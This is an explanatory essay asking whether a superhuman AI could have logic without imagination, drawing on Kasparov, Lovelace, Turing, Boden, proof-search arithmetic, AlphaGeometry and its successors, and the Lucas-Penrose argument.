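# Could a superhuman AI have logic without imagination, and does creativity require human-like learning?

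## The idea of a machine that reasons but cannot imagine

Many people expect a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) to be strong at logic and weak at imagination. They think a machine can draw conclusions, but that new ideas come from intuition, feeling or perhaps a human upbringing. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, gave one of the best-known statements of this view in a 1989 interview with the journalist Thierry Paunin, reprinted in *Garry Kasparov* by the chess historian Edward Winter. Paunin pointed out that computers had already beaten two leading grandmasters, and asked whether one would some day be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. He said that a machine was a tool to help a player prepare, and that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included "intuition and imagination". He asked whether Paunin could see a machine writing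 a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview in Paunin's place.

Kasparov had argued, in effect, that no machine would beat him at chess because chess at the top takes imagination and machines have none. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM had built. At least one of his premises must therefore be false, but we can't tell which from the result. Perhaps chess needs less imagination than he thought, or perhaps Deep Blue's search through possible moves served the same purpose as imagination in a human player. Anyone who concludes that chess never needed imagination can still contrast logical machines with imaginative people and count chess as logic. Kasparov himself kept a version of the contrast. His book *Deep Thinking*, which he discussed in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), has the subtitle *Where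 Machine Intelligence Ends and Human Creativity Begins*.

### Lovelace, Turing and the logical robot

The idea of a machine that reasons but cannot imagine is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer controlled by punched cards. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could carry out any procedure that people could spell out for it and could follow a mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate any new truth.

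Lovelace was more generous to the engine in the rest of her notes than in this famous sentence. She thought it might compose elaborate music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in its terms. She also considered having it work on arbitrarily invented mathematical laws, which would give results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, but she dismissed this as little more than a "philosophical amusement". So she accepted that the engine could produce varied and even unforeseen results. She denied that it originated any idea, and she separately doubted that results from arbitrary starting points would be worth having.

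The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in a paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could originate anything, but added that this did not prove machines could never do so. He also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. This is weak evidence of creativity, because a grocery bill that was added up wrongly can surprise us too.

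Turing's better argument was that people underrate what a machine might find by working out the consequences of facts. No actual mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes the fact in, but Turing wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume it does, which leads them to see no virtue in merely working those consequences out. He expected a critic to reply that being surprised by a machine is a creative act of the person surprised and reflects no credit on the machine. He answered that appreciating a surprise from a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act. If the question is who deserves the credit, this answer falls short, because it only puts the machine on the same footing as the book.

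Popular fiction kept the older picture. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, give examples in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 1966 *Star Trek* episode, the logical Mr Spock, who is an alien but fills the robot's role, loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and objects that Kirk's inspired play is illogical. *The Matrix* rests in part on the premise that machines would find human illogic and emotion disgusting. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is contradictory, because disgust is an emotion.

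### Mechanomorphism

Yudkowsky and Soares use the word *mechanomorphism* for the habit of thinking about an AI as if it were a "mere machine", with the limits of a stereotypical machine. It is the counterpart of anthropomorphism, thinking about an AI as if it were a person. They guess that Kasparov expected a machine's chess to feel mechanical because he supposed that chess programs followed rigid rules or copied human play without grasping the reasons for it. In their view, he was picturing a human player who could still find the logical moves but not the inspired ones. They compare this to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it contains no blood, as a human arm would. A rising human player who lost their passion for chess would be crippled, but Deep Blue had no such passion and its way of choosing moves had never depended on it.

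Turing had described much the same error in 1950. He wrote that people see thousands of machines in their lifetimes, each of which serves one limited purpose and does very few different things. They then conclude, largely without noticing, that all machines must be like this. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limits to the very small storage capacity of the machines people had seen, which engineers later increased.

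The diagnosis shows that we can't conclude anything about a system's imagination from the fact that it is a machine unless we add a premise about what machines can do, and everyday machines are a poor sample from which to draw one. It does not show that machines are creative. In *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the human brain is a physical thing, so physical things can do whatever brains do. This is a good reply to someone who thinks no physical system can invent, but it leaves open whether a given AI design can. They chose the cases in their list of failed predictions, which covers chess, pretty pictures and conversation, because the sceptics turned out wrong. A fair tally would include the sceptics' successes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise looking at how a system is built and how it behaves, and some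 systems may well turn out to be as uninventive as the stereotype.

### The working parts

The terms "logic" and "imagination" are too coarse for that kind of inspection. *Deduction* means deriving statements that must be true if the starting statements are true. For example, if every square is a rectangle and every rectangle has four right angles, then every square has four right angles. Lovelace had this in mind when she wrote that other combinations follow necessarily and without limit from a few fundamental relations.

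A *generator* is the part of a system that proposes candidates, such as chess moves, proof steps, sentences or designs. An *evaluator* is the part that scores or checks them. The two can be separate. Margaret Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004) describes art programs that generate new families of images by randomly changing their own rules. A person evaluates the images by picking the most pleasing ones, and the program breeds the next generation from those. In engineering and drug design, where people can often state clearly what counts as a good result, such a program can also do the evaluating.

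*Narrow optimisation* means training a system, or running a search, to score highly on one well-defined goal. In *What is Creativity?*, Aaron Hertzmann separates concrete goals of this kind, like winning a game of Go, from open-ended tasks like making an artwork, where people often change the goal as they work. He grants that solutions to both may be called creative, but doesn't think they are the same thing. He would call an optimiser's surprising result an unintended consequence of how somebody set up the goal. That doesn't obviously make the result less creative. A human chess player also pursues a goal that somebody else fixed, and Kasparov said in another 1989 interview, quoted by Winter, that chess players have to create new ideas.

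*Imagination* is the most slippery of these words. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several attempts to divide it up, and at least three meanings matter here:

- representing and using possibilities that are not actual or present, whatever this feels like, if it feels like anything (imagination in the functional sense);
- having mental imagery, which means picture-like or sound-like representations without the matching sensory input;
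- being inventive, that is, putting ideas together in unexpected and unconventional ways.

Everyday cases show that supposition, mental imagery and inventiveness can occur separately. In *Imagination and Creative Thinking*, Amy Kind describes two children who pretend that a playground is a sea full of pirate ships. When one of them supposes that the rival gang will get to the treasure first, she represents something that is not so, and she doesn't need a mental picture to do it. Kind also describes a man choosing paint for his living room who visualises the walls in one shade of cream and then in another. He has imagery, but comparing two colours from a set of paint chips is not inventive.

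A chess program that examines a position five moves ahead has imagination in the functional sense, because it represents a board that does not exist. It probably lacks imagination in the sense of mental imagery. Whether it is inventive is an open question, and Kasparov's examples of the novel and the poem suggest that inventiveness was a large part of what he meant.

### What counts as creative

Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. Psychologists mostly require only novelty and value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Novelty alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, two philosophers whom the entry discusses, dispute the value condition, arguing that an elaborate new torture device could be creative even if it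 did not work. Other philosophers add conditions on how the thing was produced, for instance that an agent made it. Boden asks whether computers can come up with ideas that at least appear creative, and leaves aside whether computers can be "really" creative.

Boden distinguishes three ways people arrive at creative ideas. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity works inside an existing style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds possibilities that its rules already allowed. In an article for IAI, she gives the example of another impressionist painting. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules, so that something previously impossible becomes possible. Cubism, for example, dropped classical portraiture's convention of showing a face from a single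 viewpoint, so a profile could have more than one eye.

Boden thinks the hard part for a computer is judging value, not transformation, which people tend to assume is the hardest of these because a program does only what its rules tell it to do. Programs that alter their own rules already existed when she wrote, and some had produced novel images. A sceptic could answer that a rule for changing rules is just one more rule, so the program is still exploring, only in a larger space. But the same might be true of the cubists, whose departures presumably also followed some higher-order habits of mind. Judging value is harder, in her view, because a computer can easily combine words at random, but nearly all the results will be senseless, and it needs a way of telling which ones have a point. She did not expect programs to do this well for subtle jokes any time soon, though she was writing long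 before today's language models (neural networks that learn to predict text). In the terms used above, she worried more about the evaluator than the generator, which nearly reverses the popular picture of a machine that judges ideas well but cannot produce them.

Boden also separates two meanings of "new". An idea has *personal* novelty (her term is P-creativity) if it is new to the person who thinks of it, and *historical* novelty (H-creativity) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Suppose a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but her remark is still imaginative, and a psychologist would want to know how she arrived at it. Every historically new idea is also new to its maker, so personal novelty is more basic. It can be harder to establish in a machine, because the example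 depends on the girl not having read the play, and a language model's training text may well contain both *Macbeth* and much commentary on it.

With these distinctions in hand, Kasparov's prediction comes apart into three questions that could have different answers.

Could a system be highly capable without a way to generate non-obvious candidates? It would have to rely on deduction, checking, and whatever candidates are obvious enough for anyone to list.

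In a limited sense, people have already built narrow systems that are strong at logic and poor at proposing anything. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can check exactly whether an argument holds without being able to suggest what to prove next. It is much less clear whether a system with broad abilities could have the same imbalance, or whether training on a single goal pushes a system toward it.

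**Does creativity depend on how a system learned?** Children learn through a body, by exploring, from few examples and inside a culture. Even if a system needs a good way to generate possible solutions to hard problems, it might acquire one by an entirely different route. Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, but he did not think it would need legs.

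## Why proving things takes more than deduction

Mathematics is where deduction is most likely to be enough on its own, because a formal proof consists entirely of deductions, each of which a program can check. A machine that can only make deductions could in principle find any proof that exists in standard logic, but the search would take far too long. Most of the known ways to shorten it involve proposing something that is not stated in the problem.

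### Searching for a proof by brute force

An *inference rule* lets you derive a new statement from statements of a certain form. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets you derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". In *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998), the logician Pavel Pudlak describes a proof as a sequence or tree of steps, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier steps by a rule on a finite list.

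A proof checker such as Lean takes these steps one at a time, looks up the rule and earlier statements each step relies on, and compares the symbols with the pattern the rule prescribes. It can do this without any information about where the proof is heading. Pudlak holds that every formal notion of proof must allow fast checking, which means that the checking time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the proof, so doubling the length multiplies the time by a roughly fixed factor. In Lean and Isabelle, another widely used checker, a small core program makes the final check. A bad suggestion from a person or a neural network can then waste time, but it can't get a false step accepted unless the core has a bug. No checker can tell whether the user stated the theorem they meant to prove.

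First-order logic is the standard system for reasoning about all or some of the objects in a domain, such as all numbers or some triangle. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that it is complete, meaning that if a statement is true in every situation that makes the axioms true, then it has a first-order proof. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program can go through all possible strings in order of length and check whether each one proves the statement. It will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. This program is a theorem prover with full powers of deduction but no ideas, because its generator only lists strings in order and its evaluator only checks them.

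If the statement has no proof, though, the program will run forever, and there is no general way to tell when to stop it. Pudlak notes that no computable function bounds the size of a formula's proof. Even when a short proof exists, the search usually takes too long to be practical. Suppose a prover has 30 possible moves at each step (a rule, plus the statements to apply it to) and the shortest proof has 20 steps. There are 30²⁰ paths of that length, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A computer that tried a billion paths a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The number of possible move sequences in chess grows in the same way as a program looks further ahead.

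### What a lemma is worth

A *lemma* is an intermediate statement that someone proves first and then uses to prove the theorem. Suppose somebody guesses a lemma halfway along the 20-step proof. The prover then has two ten-step searches, one from the axioms to the lemma and one from the lemma to the theorem. Each has 30¹⁰ paths, for a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, which the same computer would search in two weeks.

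The guess doesn't need to be reliable to shorten the search. A wrong lemma adds at most 1.2 × 10¹⁵ paths, so if only one guess in a hundred trillion is right, the prover can expect to search about 1.2 × 10²⁹ paths, a third as many as brute force. That would still take nearly 4 trillion years. To finish in about a year, the prover would need a generator that is right once in 27 tries. Three lemmas that divide the proof into five-step pieces would cut the search to under a hundred million paths, which would take a tenth of a second. The prover could then try hundreds of millions of wrong sets of lemmas in a year, but getting three lemmas right together is harder than getting one right.

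This arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that real provers can detect statements they have already derived and work backwards from the goal, or that useful lemmas rarely fall exactly halfway through a proof. The quality of the guesses also matters. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, so if only one of them were a useful lemma, a program that listed candidate lemmas blindly would do worse than one that listed proofs. The generator has to be far better than chance, but it can still be wrong most of the time, provided that failed guesses use little computation and the prover can detect a successful one.

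In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in a sense, a machine could manage without lemmas. His system of logic has a rule called *cut*. If a lemma follows from the premises, and the theorem follows from the premises together with the lemma, then cut allows us to conclude that the theorem follows from the premises alone. *A general analysis of cut elimination by CERes* (Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2009) describes cut as the rule that composes the proofs of simple lemmas into proofs of more complex theorems. Gentzen's *cut-elimination* theorem shows that any proof that uses cut can be rewritten as one that doesn't.

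The result matters here because cut, as Pudlak points out, is the only rule in which some of the structure of the assumptions is missing from the conclusion, leaving aside the terms that stand for particular objects. Someone who works backwards from a theorem without cut will therefore meet only pieces of the theorem, perhaps with different terms filled in. If they use cut, they have to think of a lemma, which may look nothing like the theorem. Gentzen showed that a first-order proof never strictly requires a formula from outside the theorem, which is strong support for pure deduction.

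Proofs without lemmas can be far longer. A proof can establish a lemma once and use it many times, but without the lemma it has to repeat the work at every use. If the lemma's own proof relies several times on another lemma, the copies multiply, and this alone can make the proof exponentially longer. Lemmas that nest claims about "all" and "some" objects can lengthen it even more, because each layer can add another exponential. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently described series of theorems for which this happens. Along each series, the proofs with lemmas grow slowly, while the shortest proofs without them grow like a tower of powers of two: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with almost twenty thousand digits.

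Logicians constructed these theorems to have this property, so they do not show that a typical theorem becomes impossible to prove without lemmas. Pudlak acknowledges that logicians can prove little about this, since the known lower bounds on proof length concern either artificial statements or very weak systems. Statman and Orevkov did rule out a general guarantee that proofs without lemmas will be short enough to write down. A machine that never introduces a lemma can in principle prove every theorem, but it will never finish writing the proofs of some theorems that have quite short ordinary proofs.

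### When the missing piece is a concept

In *Don't eliminate cut*, the logician George Boolos (1984) gave a first-order inference that has a manageable proof in an ordinary textbook system, where one can use lemmas. Many logic courses teach the method of trees, which has no cut rule and so doesn't allow lemmas. A tree proof of the same inference would be far too large for anyone to write.

In his second example, from the 1987 article "A Curious Inference", even first-order lemmas don't help enough. The example has five premises. Three define a function *f* of two numbers that grows extremely fast. The fourth is that the number 1 has a certain property D, and the fifth is that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has D.

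Most people see at once that this must be right. If 1 has the property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then every number reachable from 1 has it, including *f*(5, 5). A first-order derivation cannot use this reasoning directly. As Jeffrey Ketland explains in a message about the example, it roughly has to reduce *f*(5, 5) to the form "the successor of the successor of … 1". That takes at least as many successor symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos, which is more than any physical object could hold.

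Second-order logic also allows statements about collections of objects, which shortens the proof to a page or two. The main step is to define the collection containing 1 and everything we can reach from 1 by repeatedly going to the next number. We then show that applying *f* to members of this collection always gives another member, so *f*(5, 5) belongs to it. D holds of 1, and whenever it holds of a number, it holds of the next. D therefore holds of everything in the collection, including *f*(5, 5). The collection appears in neither the premises nor the conclusion, yet defining it replaces a proof too long to write out with a short one. *Boolos Curious Inference*, an entry in an online archive of proofs for Isabelle, divides the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which Isabelle verifies quickly.

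A program can do much of the remaining work by itself. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) automated the proof in Isabelle once they had supplied a suitable shorthand, which took one or two definitions. The program seems to have shown logic without imagination, since the concept came from people. But this is weak evidence that only people can supply concepts, because a program might find a definition of a line or two by trying short definitions in turn.

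### AlphaGeometry

Researchers can use geometry to measure how much such proposals contribute. Proofs in classical geometry often depend on an *auxiliary construction*, an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Later systems have overtaken it, but it is still useful to study because one program proposes constructions and another does the deduction, so researchers can switch off the proposals and see what deduction achieves alone.

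The deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed geometric rules to derive every further fact it can. It also turns each equality between angles, ratios or distances into a linear equation and solves the equations together to find new equalities. For instance, *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* imply that *b* = *d*, because 2*b* and 2*d* both equal *a* + *c*. The engine alternates between the geometric rules and the algebra until neither produces anything new, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

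If the theorem is now among the derived facts, the program stops. Otherwise, a small language model takes the problem and any points it has already added, and proposes another construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine runs again with the extra point, and the loop repeats up to 16 times. The program explores many sequences of proposals in parallel, keeping the 512 that the model scores highest.

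Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a proof that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can't prove this from the original triangle alone, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, which lets the engine complete the proof. A person could do without D by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, so whether a problem needs an extra point depends partly on which deductions the engine can make. The program added three points for one of the hardest problems in the set, from the 2015 IMO.

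The model learned all this without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, had the engine derive whatever it could, and traced each result back to the premises its proof used. Sometimes the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the result. The team relabelled such points as auxiliary constructions, which gave them about 9 million examples of helpful constructions among 100 million theorems. The method takes advantage of the fact that it is easier to identify the points a finished proof used than to predict which points will help with a new one.

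On a test set of 30 IMO problems, the geometric rules alone solved 7, and the rules plus algebra solved 14. Adding the model's points raised the total from 14 to 25. Adding points from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model of the time, raised it only to 15, and using hand-written rules to add points raised it to 18. The program still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8 candidate sequences of points instead of 512, so the model often ranked a useful point near the top.

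It also solved 21 when Trinh and colleagues trained the model only on proofs with constructions, without the usual earlier training on pure deductions. Practice at predicting the engine's deductions had apparently made the model better at proposing points. This counts against the idea that logic and invention are wholly separate faculties of a mind, since how good a proposal is depends on what can be deduced from it.

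The 30 problems slightly overstate the program's ability because they leave out about a quarter of IMO geometry, including inequalities, which its formal language could not express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the original program solves 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000 and its successor 84%, and describes the original's language model as "creative in suggesting insights". In Boden's terms, any such creativity would be exploratory, because the model picks constructions that its language already allows. It could not have introduced a new kind of concept the way Boolos's proof does.

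### How good the guesses have to be

Some later work makes the guesses look much less inspired. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, revisited a technique that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It gives every point coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and uses systematic algebra to check whether the conclusion follows, so nobody has to think of an extra point. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, all but one within five seconds on a laptop, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without the language model, solved 21. The average IMO silver medallist would solve 22.9 of the 30, and the average contestant 15.2.

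Wu's method depends on a major idea that people had centuries ago, translating geometry into algebra. The program applies that same idea to every problem, so its success doesn't show that olympiad geometry takes no imagination. The method also doesn't produce a proof that people can readily follow, and on the other problems that Sinha and colleagues could translate, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

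Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They kept AlphaGeometry's general design, wrote a deduction engine about 20 times faster, and replaced the neural network with far simpler ways of choosing points to add. Their engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. When they added points at random, it solved 25. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28.

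HAGeo uses the numerical coordinates that the engine already stores for a sample figure to calculate which midpoints, reflections and intersections happen to fall on another line or circle. For example, the midpoint between a triangle's corner and its orthocentre (the point where the three altitudes meet) always lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides. HAGeo detects this from the coordinates and makes that midpoint a candidate. It then picks from its candidates at random, up to six times in a row, and reruns the deduction. It made up to 4,096 attempts on each of the 30 problems.

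Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25 because they found a mistake in one of its published proofs. In that proof, for a 2020 problem, one step assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. They suspect errors in the program's code. A deduction engine can produce invalid proofs if its code is wrong, and Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check their own proofs by hand.

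The random guesses had the help of a much faster engine, so their score of 25 against the trained network's 24 doesn't show that they were as good. Comparing random points with HAGeo's chosen points is fairer, because both used the same engine. Duan and colleagues did this on 409 competition problems that users of a mathematics app had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The table gives the number of problems solved, with up to 2,048 or 8,192 attempts per problem.

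| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On the easiest problems, a program using random points does nearly as well as one using chosen points. Between difficulty 4 and 6, chosen points lead to about twice as many solutions, and random points still do worse with four times as many attempts. On the hardest problems, the program solves two with chosen points and none with random ones. This fits the idea that a program doesn't need each guess to be good if it can test thousands quickly, but useful guesses become rarer as problems get harder. Even so, the better guesses came from a simple rule about coincidences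 that a patient student could apply.

This approach also suits geometry unusually well. A program can measure a sample drawing before attempting a proof, and it has fairly few natural points to add. Few other branches of mathematics have both advantages. Trinh and colleagues note, for instance, that formal languages for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, are still rudimentary.

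Systems no longer need separate parts for proposing ideas and writing out deductions, because one network can do both. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that in 2025 a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each reached gold-medal level at the IMO, with complete solutions to five problems in ordinary language. AI systems have since contributed proofs of open problems.

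### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The obstacle to pure deduction discussed so far is time. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that machines face a limit in principle that human minds do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes the argument and the long debate that followed.

Lucas relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which is easy to confuse with the completeness theorem. The completeness theorem guarantees a proof of everything that follows from given axioms. The incompleteness theorem shows that the axioms can't settle every question about numbers in any consistent formal system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. For any such system S, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in S". If S proved it, S would prove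 something false. So if S is consistent, the sentence is true and S can't prove it.

Lucas then compared a machine that produces truths of arithmetic to a formal system. He argued that the machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence, but a human can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't avoid the problem, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

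The physicist Roger Penrose gave a more elaborate version in 1994. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning, and that I know my reasoning is sound, meaning it never leads to falsehoods. Then I know that F is sound, and that F together with the assumption that I am F is sound too. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove its own Gödel sentence, even though by assumption it has the same powers as I do. From this contradiction, Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human reasoning. He went on to claim that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain.

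The most damaging reply, which Lucas had already heard from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that conditional statement too. To go further, a person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Lucas answered that our inconsistencies are mistakes that we correct when we notice them, and that a truly inconsistent reasoner would believe anything. That is a fair description of people, but it doesn't show that anyone knows their own reasoning is consistent.

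Penrose's version has the same weak point, the claim that we know ourselves to be sound, which David Chalmers considers its greatest vulnerability. Drew McDermott points to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable and that only mathematicians' "unassailable" conclusions matter. McDermott considered this too vague to rescue the argument.

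Other critics accept more of Lucas's reasoning but still reject his conclusion. Paul Benacerraf argued that we might be machines too complicated for us to understand, in which case we could never write down our own Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which the rest of us can see is true but Lucas cannot consistently assert. If being unable to assert such a sentence shows that something is a machine, then Lucas is a machine too. David Lewis objected that Lucas had not shown that he could verify every truth his argument counts as part of human arithmetic. Lucas replied that his argument needs only one truth that the machine cannot prove.

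Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on whether machines can invent. A program can construct the Gödel sentence of a known system by a routine procedure, so the advantage Lucas claimed for people lies in recognising that the sentence is true. He does not address who is better at thinking of lemmas or concepts. The argument also assumes that a machine outputs only certified theorems, whereas a program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them works more like McDermott's fallible mathematicians. Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable mathematical problems of a certain type. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem alone does not show which is true.

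## How search and simulation find surprising solutions

AlphaGeometry found its proofs by proposing points and testing what followed from them. The same approach, which computer scientists call *generate-and-test*, works well wherever a program can propose candidates and score them. The program scores its first candidates, keeps the best, scores altered copies of them, and repeats until it finds something good enough or runs out of time.

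How well this works depends on whether a failed attempt gives any clue about where to look next. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card who must guess a four-digit code. Each wrong guess rules out only itself, so the thief may need all 10,000 tries. If the cash machine lit up each correct digit, ten tries would always be enough, because the thief could enter 0000, 1111 and so on, and note which digits lit up.

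Most problems fall somewhere between these extremes. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser can keep adding more until the yield drops. This method, called hill-climbing, can miss the best solution when results improve, worsen and then improve again. Cziko imagines a blood-pressure drug that works slightly at a low dose, hardly at all at a middle dose, and best at a high dose. Someone who starts low and accepts only improvements will never discover the high dose. To avoid this problem, a program can occasionally try something far from its current best, or keep a varied population of candidates. Another method, novelty search, rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones.

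### Blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that human creative thought also works like this. People try out ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do, a process he called *blind variation and selective retention*. He claimed that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". He reasoned that anyone who goes beyond what is known cannot tell in advance what will work.

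Cziko concedes that this is nearly true by definition, so he looks for counterexamples. A locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, which produces a working key without trial and error. A computer also gains new abilities when someone copies software onto it. Cziko replies that copying software only passes on knowledge that programmers had already acquired by trial and error.

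Neural networks are a harder case for Campbell. The usual training method calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the network's errors and makes it, so the variation isn't blind. Cziko answers that this kind of training can get stuck on a poor solution, and people then have to start again from new random values. But he was writing in the mid-1990s, and the same kind of training has since produced far more capable networks, so his answer looks weaker now.

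"Blind" variation does not have to be random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, says that Campbell never required randomness, and admits that he mistakenly equated the two as the theory's main advocate in psychology. A program that tries every small change to its best design in a fixed order has no more information about which will succeed than one that picks changes at random, and it may do about as well.

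Simonton defines the creativity of an idea, for the person who has it, as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three range from 0 to 1. An unlikely idea (*p* = 0.1) that turns out very useful (*u* = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores about 0.41. An idea scores zero if the person fully knew in advance how useful it would be, even if it is very useful.

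Simonton considers it a strength that the need for blind variation follows from this definition. But we can't learn much about how people think from a theory that follows from a definition of creativity, because the theory would still be true if people nearly always guessed well and tested very little.

Testing also limits how far a creative idea can break the rules. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a creative surprise is an idea that somebody would rank highly after judging it, but would have reached late in their search. An engineer who builds horse-drawn carriages would put a car near the bottom of their list of designs to try, because lighting fuel on board sounds like a way to destroy the vehicle. The car moves to the top once the engineer sees how well it carries passengers. It breaks the engineer's rule against fire, but nobody would call it creative if it burned up instead of getting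 people somewhere.

On this account, whether a solution is surprising depends on who is searching. Someone whose search always began with the best option would never be surprised by a good solution, though it might amaze everyone else.

Generate-and-test fits art less well than chess, where the rules fix what counts as winning. Gabora (2013) argues that each sketch Picasso made for *Guernica* affected the criteria by which he judged the next. The sketches therefore can't be treated as alternatives judged by the same test. A program could update its evaluator after every sketch, but then much of the creative work might lie in how the evaluator changes, which generate-and-test does not explain.

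### Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice

On 10 February 1996, in the first game of a match that Kasparov later won, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". The move broke up his pawns and opened the board. He saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but he sensed that it probably would. He had assumed that a computer would never play such a move, because computers mostly judged positions by counting material.

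Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so it was not sacrificing the pawn.

A chess program of this type generates the legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on. When it reaches the limit of its search, its evaluator scores the resulting positions. The program then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move, to find the score each of its possible moves can guarantee. It skips branches that cannot affect the answer.

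If the program looks only three moves ahead, every line in which Black keeps the captured pawn ends with White a pawn down, so the sacrifice scores badly. If it searches past the sixth move, White has regained the pawn, and the main difference left is that Black's position is worse. The program therefore finds the sacrifice by searching further with the evaluator it already has, without needing a rule about when to give up material for long-term advantages.

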